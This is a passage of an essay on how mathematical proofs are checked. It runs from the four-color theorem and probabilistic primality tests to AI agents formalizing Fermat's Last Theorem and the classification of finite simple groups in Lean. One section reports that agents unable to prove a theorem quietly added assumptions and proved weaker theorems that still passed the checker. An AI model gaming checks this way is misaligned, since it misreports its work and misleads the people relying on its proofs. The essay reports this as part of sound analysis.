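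Even a perfect correspondence between informal proofs and formal derivations may not explain why mathematicians were right before anyone had written the derivations. Weatherall and Wolfson think the correspondence exists because logicians designed formal systems to fit existing methods of proof. On their view, success in formalizing proofs shows that the logicians designed the systems well. This answers Avigad's mystery, at least for the kinds of reasoning the logicians had in mind.

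Burgess and De Toffoli give a more general reason. In logic, premises imply a conclusion if every interpretation of the terms that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. In 1929 Gödel proved that whenever this holds in first-order logic, the usual setting for the axioms of set theory, a formal derivation exists. A reader who correctly sees that a conclusion must be true if the premises are, whatever the terms refer to, has therefore shown that a derivation exists without thinking about one. That derivation may be enormously long and look nothing like the proof. On this account Mac Lane can be right that correct proofs and derivations go together, and Rav can be right that readers judge by meaning. Burgess and De Toffoli also consider much of the dispute misguided because "formalizable" has several senses and the two sides often use different ones.

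This distinction matters in practice for autoformalization, because an AI system need not follow the author's proof. DeDeo and Duede note that AlphaProof's Lean proofs of Euclid's theorem on primes don't clearly match the steps a person would take. In February 2026, AI tools from the company Math, Inc. unexpectedly finished a human team's formalization of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions. Avigad, whom DeDeo and Duede quote, called the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the result and the team had wanted to understand it better and build up the library. A formal proof of a new theorem would be worth much more. But if the AI system has proved the theorem in a different way, a referee who learns that the theorem is true still has to check the author's proof.

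## Assurance without a readable proof: computer calculation and probabilistic proofs

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-color theorem had too many cases for anyone to check without a computer. Mathematicians had to decide whether to believe a theorem whose whole proof nobody had read.

Appel and Haken followed the plan of Kempe's failed proof. Suppose some map needs five colors, and choose one with as few countries as possible, so that four colors are enough for every smaller map. They listed small arrangements of neighboring countries and proved that the list is an unavoidable set, which means that the supposed map must contain at least one of the arrangements. They also proved that each arrangement is a reducible configuration, which means that the supposed map cannot contain it. So no map needs five colors.

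A single country with four neighbors is reducible, because any four-coloring of the rest of the map can be adjusted, if necessary, to free a color for that country. If the neighbors use at most three colors, one is already free. Otherwise they are, in order, red, green, blue and yellow. The red neighbor belongs to a chain of connected red and blue countries. If this chain does not reach the blue neighbor, swapping red and blue along it frees red. If it does, it separates the green neighbor from the yellow one. The chain of green and yellow countries containing the green neighbor then can't reach the yellow one, and swapping green and yellow along that chain frees green.

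The computer did the same for larger arrangements. The countries around an arrangement form a ring, and the program had to check that every coloring of the ring either extends to the countries inside or can be turned, by swaps outside, into one that does. A ring of four countries has 84 colorings. Sixty leave a color free, and swaps can turn the other 24 into colorings that do. A ring of fourteen has 4,782,972 colorings, or 199,291 if colorings that differ only in the names of the colors count as one.

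To show that a list is unavoidable, mathematicians give each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbors. By Euler's formula, the charges add up to 12 on any map where three countries meet at every corner. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* that the known proofs then move charge between nearby countries by fixed rules. This doesn't change the total, so some country ends up with a positive charge, and every neighborhood where this can happen contains an arrangement from the list.

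Appel and Haken's list had 1,936 configurations at first and 1,482 later, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes a 1978 lecture in which Haken said that the computer could have printed the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" At ten minutes a page, reading it would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, and a tired reader would probably make more mistakes than the machine.

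Early critics also worried about the machine, for example that a surge of electricity might make it skip the one configuration that would have invalidated the proof. In 1997 another team published a simpler proof with 633 configurations, which mathematicians accepted at once. It also needed a computer, as has every correct proof since.

### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing the idea of proof. He held that a proof should be convincing, formalizable, and surveyable, meaning that people can go through all of it. Nobody could survey the four-color proof, because one of its lemmas, that every configuration on the list is reducible, rested on the computer's work. Our reasons for believing that lemma include the reliability of the program and the hardware, which we know from experience. Tymoczko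 concluded that the theorem is partly empirical knowledge, closer to an experimental result than mathematicians usually consider their theorems to be. Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the debate that followed with Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

Tymoczko also imagined mathematicians on Mars who trust a genius called Simon. Simon's proofs become too long for anyone else to follow, and eventually the others accept "Simon says" as justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although we have better grounds for trusting computers.

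Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that by this reasoning much of traditional mathematics is empirical too. Anyone who does a long calculation on paper relies on their eyesight, their memory and the writing not changing. Detlefsen and Luker accept that calculation brings an empirical element into proof but deny that Appel and Haken were the first to introduce it. Gamburd's defense is instead that people devised the strategy, understood why it worked, and left only the tedious part to the machine.

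In another philosophical response, Edward Swart proposed a new name in 1980 for such results, as a category halfway between a conjecture and a theorem, according to Big Think. Some computer results fit this category well. In 1989 Clement Lam finished a search showing that there is no projective plane of order ten, an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines with eleven points on each line, in which any two lines meet at exactly one point. The search took about 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer. Hales reports that Lam declined to call the result a proof because programming mistakes are so easy to make, and that in 2013 no one had yet verified it independently. Readers have much less to check when a search finds nothing than when it finds a plane, whose lines could be published and checked pair by pair.

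### The Miller–Rabin test

A search can also be random. The Miller–Rabin test, based on work by Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, can show that a number is very likely prime without proving it. A number greater than 1 that isn't prime is called composite.

Take 91 as an example, and choose a smaller number a, the base. If 91 were prime, a⁹⁰ would leave remainder 1 on division by 91, by a theorem of Fermat's. So 91 would divide

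a⁹⁰ − 1 = (a⁴⁵ − 1)(a⁴⁵ + 1).

If 91 were prime, a⁴⁵ would have to leave remainder 1 or 90 when divided by 91, because a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors. But 2⁴⁵ leaves 57. This proves that 91 is composite, and 2 is called a witness. Like Lucas's calculation for 2⁶⁷ − 1, this calculation doesn't produce a factor.

For any odd n above 3, n − 1 = 2ˢd for some s and some odd d. A base a is a witness if, on division by n, aᵈ does not leave remainder 1 and none of the powers aᵈ, a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ, … up to exponent (n − 1)/2 leaves remainder n − 1.

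Not every base is a witness. Since 10³ is 1 less than 11 × 91, 10⁴⁵ leaves remainder 90 on division by 91, and 91 passes the test for base 10. Such bases are a minority because 91 = 7 × 13, and 91 passes only for certain combinations of remainders on division by 7 and 13. Among bases that share no factor with 91, a⁴⁵ leaves 1 or 6 on division by 7, and 1, 5, 8 or 12 on division by 13. All eight combinations are equally common, and only two of them, 1 with 1 and 6 with 12, let 91 pass, so a quarter of these bases are not witnesses. Bases that do share a factor with 91 are always witnesses.

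Rabin proved that for every odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible bases are witnesses. The probability that a random base is not a witness is therefore at most 1/4, and the probability that none of twenty independently chosen bases is a witness is at most (1/4)²⁰, or about one in 10¹².

People often misread this as the probability that a number is composite if it has passed. It is the probability that a number passes if it is composite. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, uses Bayes's theorem to get from one to the other:

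P(composite, given twenty passes) ≤ (1/4)²⁰ × P(composite)/P(prime).

The probabilities on the right describe what one believed before the test. About one in 345 odd numbers with 300 digits is prime, so if a randomly chosen one passes the test twenty times, the chance that it is composite is at most about one in three billion. If only one candidate in a trillion were prime, this bound would be about 0.91, which gives almost no assurance. Easwaran adds that being a "probable prime" is no more a mathematical property of a number than being written in red ink.

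### Fallis's challenge

Encryption software relies on probabilistic primality tests, but mathematicians won't add a number to the list of largest known primes without a deductive proof. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, finds no good reason for this refusal. He quotes the computer scientist David Harel, who joked that very likely answers are good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", but not for mathematics.

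Fallis argues that unreliability can't be the reason mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs, because they accept long proofs that are more likely to be wrong. They also accept trial division, which proves that n is prime by checking that no whole number from 2 to √n divides it. He considers trial division less reliable than the probabilistic Miller–Rabin test because it takes many more calculations, each of which could go wrong.

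His conclusion holds, although the number of calculations is not quite the right comparison, since most wrong divisions would do no harm. If n is the product of two large primes, only one division shows that n is composite, and a single error there makes n look prime. Twenty random bases include at least fifteen witnesses on average, and errors would have to hide all of them to make n look prime. A faulty program could make either method give wrong results.

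Fallis considers several other reasons mathematicians might have for rejecting probabilistic proofs. They want proofs that explain, but they accept trial division as proof even though it explains nothing. They want to be able to find mistakes later, but anyone who doubts a Miller–Rabin result can try more bases. They build theorems on other theorems, so small risks add up, but a million results, each with a one in 10¹² chance of being wrong, have at most a one in a million chance of including an error. Perhaps mathematicians value deduction for its own sake, or mind being wrong through bad luck more than through carelessness. Fallis thinks either preference would explain their refusal but wouldn't justify it.

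*Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions* tries to explain this by a comparison with lottery tickets. Most people would hesitate to say they know their ticket has lost just because the odds against it were a million to one. But Easwaran had already pointed out that the odds printed on a ticket are the same whether it wins or loses, while the outcome of a Miller–Rabin test depends on whether the number is prime.

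### Easwaran's answer and Jackson's objection

Easwaran grants all of Fallis's points but answers that deductive proofs are transferable and probabilistic ones are not. A proof is transferable if its steps alone can convince an expert who does not trust the author. The term comes from a remark Rabin made at a meeting in 2005.

A report of random trials fails this test even if the author lists every base. Someone who wanted 91 to look prime could report the bases 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. Readers who repeated the calculations would find no mistake, because 91 passes for all five. They would have to trust that the author chose the bases at random.

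If everyone agrees on a fixed list of bases in advance, a dishonest author could choose a composite number that passes the test for every base on the list. The composite number 3,215,031,751, for example, passes for bases 2, 3, 5 and 7. This matters if a theorem needs a prime of a certain kind and the author can choose which one.

Easwaran's argument is about mathematicians as a community. Someone working alone who has chosen the bases at random has excellent evidence and no need to transfer it. A community that publishes only transferable proofs can re-examine them when its standards rise, and none of its members needs special authority. *Deductive proofs* (2012) links transferability to the idea that a deductive proof has a "built-in opponent", a doubting reader whose objections the author has to answer in advance.

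Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can run their own trials. The author's list of bases is a historical detail, like the remark "I first proved Lemma 4 in a different way", and readers don't need to believe it. The author transfers the claim that the number is prime and a method anyone can use to become convinced of it.

Easwaran had anticipated this reply and objected that the reader's trials differ from the author's, so they do not share the same proof. Jackson answers that the same is true of ordinary proofs. If a proof says that 3/10 < 4/13, one reader will cross-multiply to get 39 < 40 and another will compare decimals. Requiring every reader to follow identical steps would rule out most proofs that journals publish.

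Jackson is right that readers can run the trials themselves instead of trusting the author, but they cannot pass on the results in a form that others can check. A reader who fills a gap in an ordinary proof can write down the missing lines for the next reader to judge, while a reader who has tried twenty random bases can only report having done so, and the next reader must run the trials again. For the Miller–Rabin test that takes little effort, so this is a rather weak reason to refuse the evidence altogether.

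Fallis reached a similar conclusion in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*. He accepted that he had overlooked what mathematicians want as a group, but argued that the collective aims that transferability serves do not explain why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs.

### Transferability in three hard cases

The classification of finite simple groups is a long proof written by people. Easwaran counts such proofs as transferable because a doubter can look up any step, even though every reader will take some parts on trust. But from 1983 to 2004, a doubter who looked up the quasithin groups would have found no complete proof. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro describes a more general problem, which is that mathematicians accept some proofs containing real mistakes that other experts can correct without much new mathematics.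 The text of such a proof won't convince a careful expert until someone has corrected it.

The newest proof of the four-color theorem rests on a calculation that anyone with a large enough computer can repeat. Inoue and colleagues use more than 8,000 configurations, because they also wanted a faster way to color maps. Their programs sort the possible neighborhoods, of which there are more than 2¹⁰⁰, into groups. Inoue's team proves in the text that the method is sound, gives it in a simplified programming notation, and publishes the C++ code. A reader can check the argument, check that the code matches it, and run the code, which takes a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores and would take nearly three days on an eight-core laptop.

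Easwaran considers calculations like this borderline. The reader can see why the program should work and can repeat the same steps, but needs a machine to carry them out. Rerunning the program can catch a hardware fault but not a mistake in the program, which would give the same wrong answer again. A second program written by someone else is better protection against such mistakes.

On the panel reported by Davenport and colleagues, the mathematician Bjorn Poonen asked what a referee should do if a calculation costs too much to run twice, or uses commercial software whose methods nobody outside the company can inspect. A calculation by one of his colleagues used 580,000 cores and cost about $20,000. At that price, most readers will take the author's word for the result, as they would with a physics experiment.

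OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 was machine-checked, but Gamburd, writing soon after its release, knew of nobody who had read even its 166 pages of text in full. The Lean version has 616,000 lines and would take about 1,700 hours to read at ten seconds a line.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing claims verified in Lean, as he does, is "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider himself to know OpenAI's results until he has studied them and become convinced. In his view, Lean automates the role of the skeptic, who resists every claim the prover has not established, but mathematicians also apply this skepticism to their own mental pictures. For example, someone who tries and fails to imagine a straight line crossing a circle at three points comes to see why this is impossible.

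Friedman's description fits a reader who sees only an announcement that Lean has accepted a proof. It fits less well if the reader has the files and runs the kernel on them, because that reader relies on the kernel and not on OpenAI. A reader of somebody else's random trials, by contrast, has to trust whoever ran them. Anyone can also test Lean by giving it a false proof and checking whether Lean rejects it, whereas Tymoczko's Martians had no way to test Simon.

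The Lean proof is therefore about as transferable, by Easwaran's definition, as a very long human proof. It contains every step, but few people will ever consider them. Friedman's standard for knowledge is stricter, and hardly anyone has ever met it for the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians have used for more than forty years.

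## Formalizing research proofs: what step-by-step rechecking found

Probably nobody has ever read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but in October 2026 a computer checked a version of it down to the axioms. Formalization is the closest thing to an experiment on how well mathematicians check proofs. Someone takes a proof that experts have accepted, spells out every step, and sees which steps fail. This is a harder test than a second referee, who may skip the same plausible passage as the first.

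### How a formalization proceeds

Large projects usually start from a blueprint, a document that divides the proof into definitions and lemmas and records how they depend on each other. The formalizers write the definitions in the proof assistant's language, then state each lemma and leave its proof blank. In Lean, they type "sorry" where the proof should be. People or AI systems can then fill the blanks in any order, because a proof may use an earlier lemma that hasn't been proved yet. The kernel checks each proof as it comes in. At the end, Lean can list everything the main theorem assumes, which should be only Lean's three standard axioms. If any proof the theorem depends on still contains a "sorry", that also appears on the list.

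An error in the informal proof usually shows up as a lemma that nobody can prove, but a lemma can also go unproved for other reasons. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an AI-assisted formalization of a large part of finite group theory. They found it hard to tell at first whether the source was wrong, the formalizer had mistranslated it, or some earlier result was missing. A referee who gets stuck has much the same problem but, unlike a formalizer, can give the author the benefit of the doubt.

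A counterexample shows that a lemma is false as stated. The formalizer then weakens the lemma, and the proof assistant reports an error in every later proof that needed the stronger version.

### The projects people did by hand

In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a formalization of the four-color theorem in Rocq, following the 1997 proof with its 633 configurations. That proof combined a written argument with separate computer programs, and readers had to check that the two fitted together. In Gonthier's version, Rocq's kernel checked both. Much of his work went into facts about maps in the plane that other authors had expected readers to see for themselves.

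Gonthier then led a team that spent six years formalizing the odd-order theorem, which Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 in a 255-page paper. The theorem implies that a finite simple group with an odd number of elements must be cyclic, and it was an early step towards the classification. According to Nie and colleagues, the formalization has about 150,000 lines, about 40,000 for the theorem itself and the rest for libraries. The team worked mainly from two later accounts that had reorganized the argument, so they confirmed the theorem but did not check the 1963 paper line by line.

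Hales's formalization of the proof of the Kepler conjecture took eleven years and about 20 work-years, and produced about 500,000 lines. It also followed a rewritten version of the proof, and writing out that version was enough to expose the gap that Hales and his colleagues repaired in 2009.

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, the critic of Mochizuki's proof, challenged formalizers to check a theorem of his own because he doubted that anyone else had checked it. He and Dustin Clausen needed the theorem to apply their new framework for combining algebra with topology to the real numbers. Study groups around the world were reading the work, but as far as Scholze knew they had all stopped short of the proof. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists, led by Johan Commelin, took up the challenge, which became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They finished in July 2022 after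 about 18 months and 90,000 lines of code.

The proof needed only small corrections. Scholze wrote at the halfway point that one of them had made him sweat a little. The proof measures the sizes of certain objects by taking a greatest lower bound, and it had overlooked that the bound need not be attained. Weierstrass exposed the same oversight in Riemann's use of the Dirichlet principle, but here the repair took only minor changes. Scholze thought an informal check would probably have missed the problem. He also said he had not understood why his argument worked until the formalizers had to spell out some geometry it relied on.

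### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. The blueprint for its first phase ran to 86 pages, and mathematicians expected the work to take years. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, set out to see how far Claude could get, and Claude had a complete proof 11 days later.

Dozens of Claude agents, copies of the model working autonomously, shared the work. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating. Peng then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It stores the project as a graph in which each theorem points to the theorems that depend on it, and the agents used this graph to choose what to prove next. It keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which makes checking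 faster and lets several agents work at once. It also stores a description of each theorem in ordinary language, so agents could search for an existing result instead of proving it again. Peng's only mathematical input was to occasionally tell the agents which theorem to finish soon.

The finished proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude proved about 800 more that turned out to be unnecessary. The agents produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write), or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

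Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, he recalls trying to compile it in a sandbox, since AI-written code might in theory delete his files. His computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine, and he then confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

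According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), Claude formalized a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, not the more modern proof that Buzzard's project follows. Claude also proved some results only in the cases it needed. Barry Mazur had determined which points of finite order an elliptic curve over the rational numbers can have. Claude's code develops only enough of this work to handle the curves that a solution of Fermat's equation would produce, so it would not have revealed a mistake by Mazur that affected only other curves.

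Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared selected parts of the Lean code with the papers it was based on. One AI agent reported the differences, and a second checked the report against both the code and the papers. Some intermediate theorems matched closely, while others covered only the special curves or used different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated established an error in the papers or the code.

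### The finite simple groups in 24 days

The classification of finite simple groups was a harder test, because its proof is spread over about 500 articles and nobody had put them together. The company Axiom Math started formalizing it on October 1, 2026, with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. On October 26, it announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by its engineers and mathematicians, had finished. The result has about 43.1 million lines of Lean. It draws on 715 papers and books, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

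Much of the difficulty was in managing the agents. The fullest account, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), explains that early on, agents that couldn't prove a theorem often added a convenient assumption and proved a weaker theorem instead. Lean accepted these proofs because the weaker theorems were true, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on such assumptions. On October 13 the agents wrote code all day and completed only one milestone. The remaining tasks contained many hidden smaller problems, and the agents could not judge how much work was left. Axiom split the tasks up and made the agents explain how the pieces would combine to prove the original theorem.

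The agents also produced code faster than Lean could recheck it. Changing one basic theorem could require Lean to recheck everything that depended on it, so the engineers had to build a system that let agents reuse results Lean had already confirmed.

Axiom's agents logged hundreds of anomalies in the published proof, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Most were misprints, mistakes in tables, or conditions an author had forgotten to state, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that it had to resolve.

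One error was in the two volumes by Aschbacher and Smith that closed the quasithin gap in 2004. A lemma there states that two quantities are always equal, but the agents found a group, SL₂(5), for which one is 1 and the other is 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality corrected the lemma, but a later argument needed the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases. Nie and colleagues also mention that, before the formalization, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon had supplied a case missing from the original proof.

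### The false assertion behind the Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. An involution is a non-identity element t of a group that gives the identity when applied twice. Its centralizer, C(t), consists of the elements that commute with t, meaning that applying them before or after t gives the same result. Group theorists identify simple groups largely by studying these centralizers.

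The theorem is about centralizers with an unexpected part of odd size. A normal subgroup of G is a group inside G by which G can be divided, and O(G) is the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) calls G unbalanced if, for some involution t with centralizer C(t), O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

For example, the even rearrangements of seven objects form a simple group of 2,520 elements, so O(G) contains only the identity. Let t swap object 1 with 2 and object 3 with 4. The rearrangement that moves 5 to 6, 6 to 7 and 7 back to 5 commutes with t. This rearrangement, its inverse and the identity make up O(C(t)), so the group is unbalanced.

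In 1979 Gilman and Solomon conjectured the theorem and proved one in a chain of results meant to establish it. Under the theorem, the imbalance can come only from certain simple groups inside G: the groups of Lie type over number systems of odd size, the alternating groups of odd degree (such as the one above), and two others.

In a proof published in 1986, John Walter asserted that a particular family of simple groups is closed under a certain operation. The operation takes a group in the family and an involution, and picks out the simple groups inside the involution's centralizer. The agents found that the assertion fails for PSL₂(49).

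PSL₂(49) consists of two-by-two matrices of determinant 1, with each matrix M counted as the same as −M. The entries come from a number system with 49 elements, written a + bi, where a and b are remainders on division by 7 and i² = −1. Replacing i with −i in every entry turns each matrix into another matrix in the group. Doing this twice restores the original matrix, so the replacement acts as an involution in a slightly larger group.

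The centralizer of this operation in PSL₂(49) consists of the matrices it leaves unchanged. The operation replaces i with −i, so it fixes every matrix whose entries don't contain i. These matrices form PSL₂(7), a simple group of 168 elements. The operation also fixes matrices whose entries are all multiples of i, because it turns M into −M, which counts as the same matrix. The centralizer therefore has 336 elements, but its only nonabelian simple subgroup is PSL₂(7). Walter's family includes PSL₂(49) but excludes PSL₂(7), because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of 2.

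A group theorist can confirm this calculation in minutes, but the assertion stood for forty years. Readers of Walter's paper had no particular reason to try 49, whereas the agents had to derive the assertion before they could continue.

The theorem itself is true. Axiom could have switched to a more recent proof, but according to 虎嗅网, this would have added many prerequisites. The company instead consulted Richard Lyons and Solomon, who had both worked on the classification. A theory Solomon published in 1976 suggested another approach, and the agents made it work by proving a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", which appears in a 35-page paper on the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that uses methods from the original proof and doesn't need the new theorem. Walter's contemporaries could therefore probably have repaired his proof if someone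 had noticed the mistake.

### What the count of errors measures

All these theorems held up, though some of the written arguments for them failed. The classification had 34 noteworthy problems in about 15,000 pages, or roughly one every 440 pages. Even if each were in a different article, they would affect about 7 percent of the 500 articles, whereas by Lamport's count Bergman reported serious errors in a third of the papers he reviewed. The two figures use different definitions of an error, and group theorists had been rereading and patching this literature for decades before Axiom's agents checked it.

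The count also depends on what the agents wrote down. Their job was to produce proofs that Lean's kernel would accept, and an agent that can't make a published step work may find another way to the same result. Nie and colleagues explicitly allow this. Their reviewers, also AI agents, check whether the sources support each formal statement and whether any departure is justified, but don't require it to reproduce the original. Once Lean has accepted the result, only the agent's notes can show a reader whether a published step held or the agent replaced it. Axiom kept such notes and is preparing a list of errata in consultation with group theorists. But according to 机器之心, only Axiom has reviewed the project so far.

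Agents that can repair proofs are better at establishing theorems, but they are less useful for testing how well people checked the original proofs. A program that could only translate proofs would stop at every gap, and someone could count the stops.

Formalizers also identify false statements more conclusively than they identify missing arguments. An agent formalizing the proof Wiles announced in June 1993 would presumably have got stuck on the Euler system, as Wiles did, but it could not have settled the matter with a counterexample because the theorem was true.

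Nearly all the evidence comes from famous work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists major theorems that people or AI systems have formalized. Besides those described here, it includes sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions and sphere eversion (turning a sphere inside out). Many experts had studied such theorems before anyone formalized them, so ordinary papers probably contain more errors per page.

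Formalizers who work through less prominent papers report many small mistakes. In a discussion with Paulson, Weber and others on the Isabelle users' mailing list, a formalizer who signs as Manuel said he had found numerous mistakes in the previous few years. Most were easy to fix and so minor that nobody published a correction. When he wrote to authors about more serious ones, roughly half replied. His experience is further evidence that published corrections undercount errors.

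Experts may also not regard a formalizer's finding as an error. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly agree to disagree. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom's system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but not proved. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem at Harvard dozens of times, called his colleagues, who told him that it made sense and that Aumann knew this. They seem to have regarded the gap as an ordinary omission rather than a broken proof.

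### How the cost has fallen

| Project | Finished | Lines | Time | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-order theorem | 2012 | 150,000 | 6 years | a team of people |
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | 500,000 | 11 years | people, about 20 work-years |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 2022 | 90,000 | 18 months | a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists |
| Parts of the classification (Nie and colleagues) | 2026 | 994,000 | 7 months | AI agents with human help |
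| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | 13 million | 11 days | dozens of AI agents |
| Whole classification (Axiom) | 2026 | 43.1 million | 24 days | dozens of AI agents, directed by people |

Line counts are a poor measure of work, since programs in different systems are not comparable and an AI agent has little reason to be brief. The time taken to formalize the odd-order theorem is a fairer comparison. Gonthier's team took six years, while Nie and colleagues formalized several major theorems, including this one, in seven months. Reservoir's *odd-order* (2026) describes another Lean version, completed in July 2026.

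The times for the recent projects leave out earlier work that the agents could build on. Axiom's 24 days do not include the seven months behind Nie and colleagues' code, from which Axiom took about 1.2 million lines, or the years that volunteers spent on Mathlib. Anthropic does not give a price for its project. At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, six billion would cost $150,000, excluding the cost of the text the agents had to read. The Kepler project might have cost roughly $2 million, assuming twenty work-years at $100,000 each.

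The agents can now also supply the background that made advanced subjects so laborious to formalize. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version, about 16 million lines long, of a 7,500-page online reference on algebraic geometry. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started the Stacks Project in 2005, and hundreds of mathematicians have since contributed. The project requires a proof for every theorem and a reference for every step, which makes it unusually easy to formalize. Each theorem has a permanent tag, and the Lean version uses the same tags, so a reader can compare the two. Someone formalizing a new paper in the subject can now cite these theorems instead of proving them first.

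Formalizing such background was probably most of the work for Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom's two projects needed between 2,000 and 3,000 lines per page of source. At 2,500 lines a page, Claude's 13 million lines would cover about 5,000 pages, far more than the 129 in Wiles's paper. Claude had to prove whatever it needed from the earlier literature, most of which the referees in 1993 could trust without rechecking.

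Individuals can manage smaller projects. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers took three days and used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Referees could manage a project of that size, but a new paper would probably be harder, because Vinogradov's theorem dates from 1937 and textbooks explain its proof in full.

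## What a machine check leaves for people to check

A referee who receives a Lean proof with a paper no longer has to go through every step, but must find out what Lean has checked. In November 2026 Buzzard published four questions for such referees. As quoted in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, the questions are whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Referees can answer the last three mostly with software, but the first requires a reader who understands both the mathematics and the code.

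### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Buzzard gives a one-line Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles and looks right at first glance but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it.

This version has no proof, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to state the twin prime conjecture by writing that there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q with (p − q)² ≤ 4. This is correct with ordinary subtraction, but when Lean subtracts natural numbers, the result never goes below 0. So 3 − 5, 3 − 7 and 3 − 11 are all 0, and 3 forms a suitable pair with every larger prime. Since there are infinitely many primes,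 the statement follows at once. Terence Tao warns that such errors let people prove a claim "on a technicality", and considers the risk greater if AI also wrote the formal statement.

Some Lean code does not state its paper's main theorem at all. Buzzard reports on Xena that the main theorem is missing from the code for about 38 (13 percent) of the 290 OpenAI theorems from October 2026 that came with Lean code. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the main theorem is also missing from the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, Grothendieck's idea about shapes and paths that Kapranov and Voevodsky had worked on. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression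 is that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. But a reader who hears only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that the code covers its main theorem.

Even when the code does state the theorem, reading the statement can take a lot of work. The file with Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

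Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly. The theorem puts every finite simple group on a list. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the statement would be false and, like the faulty Fermat statement, impossible to prove. But someone still has to read the definitions, because a proof doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it adds extra groups to the list, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

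### Short statements with their own definitions

When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, it put the formal statements in twelve files, separate from the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured these files to be 379 times smaller than the proofs. The longest-disputed statement, about a conjecture of Alain Connes, takes 223 lines, which they consider an afternoon's reading for the right person.

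The 218 local definitions make the reading hard. Every file imports Mathlib but defines the central ideas locally. The file on spherical codes has 60 definitions for four theorems. Another, on finding the nearest point of a lattice, has 40, including its own versions of Turing machines and NP, a standard class of computational problems. Many people have read Mathlib's definitions, but OpenAI's records list the release only as "agent-reviewed".

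Kallel and El Louadi describe six ways in which a formal statement can differ from the intended one. They offer them as a list of things to check, so an entry in this table is not necessarily an error:

| Possible mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
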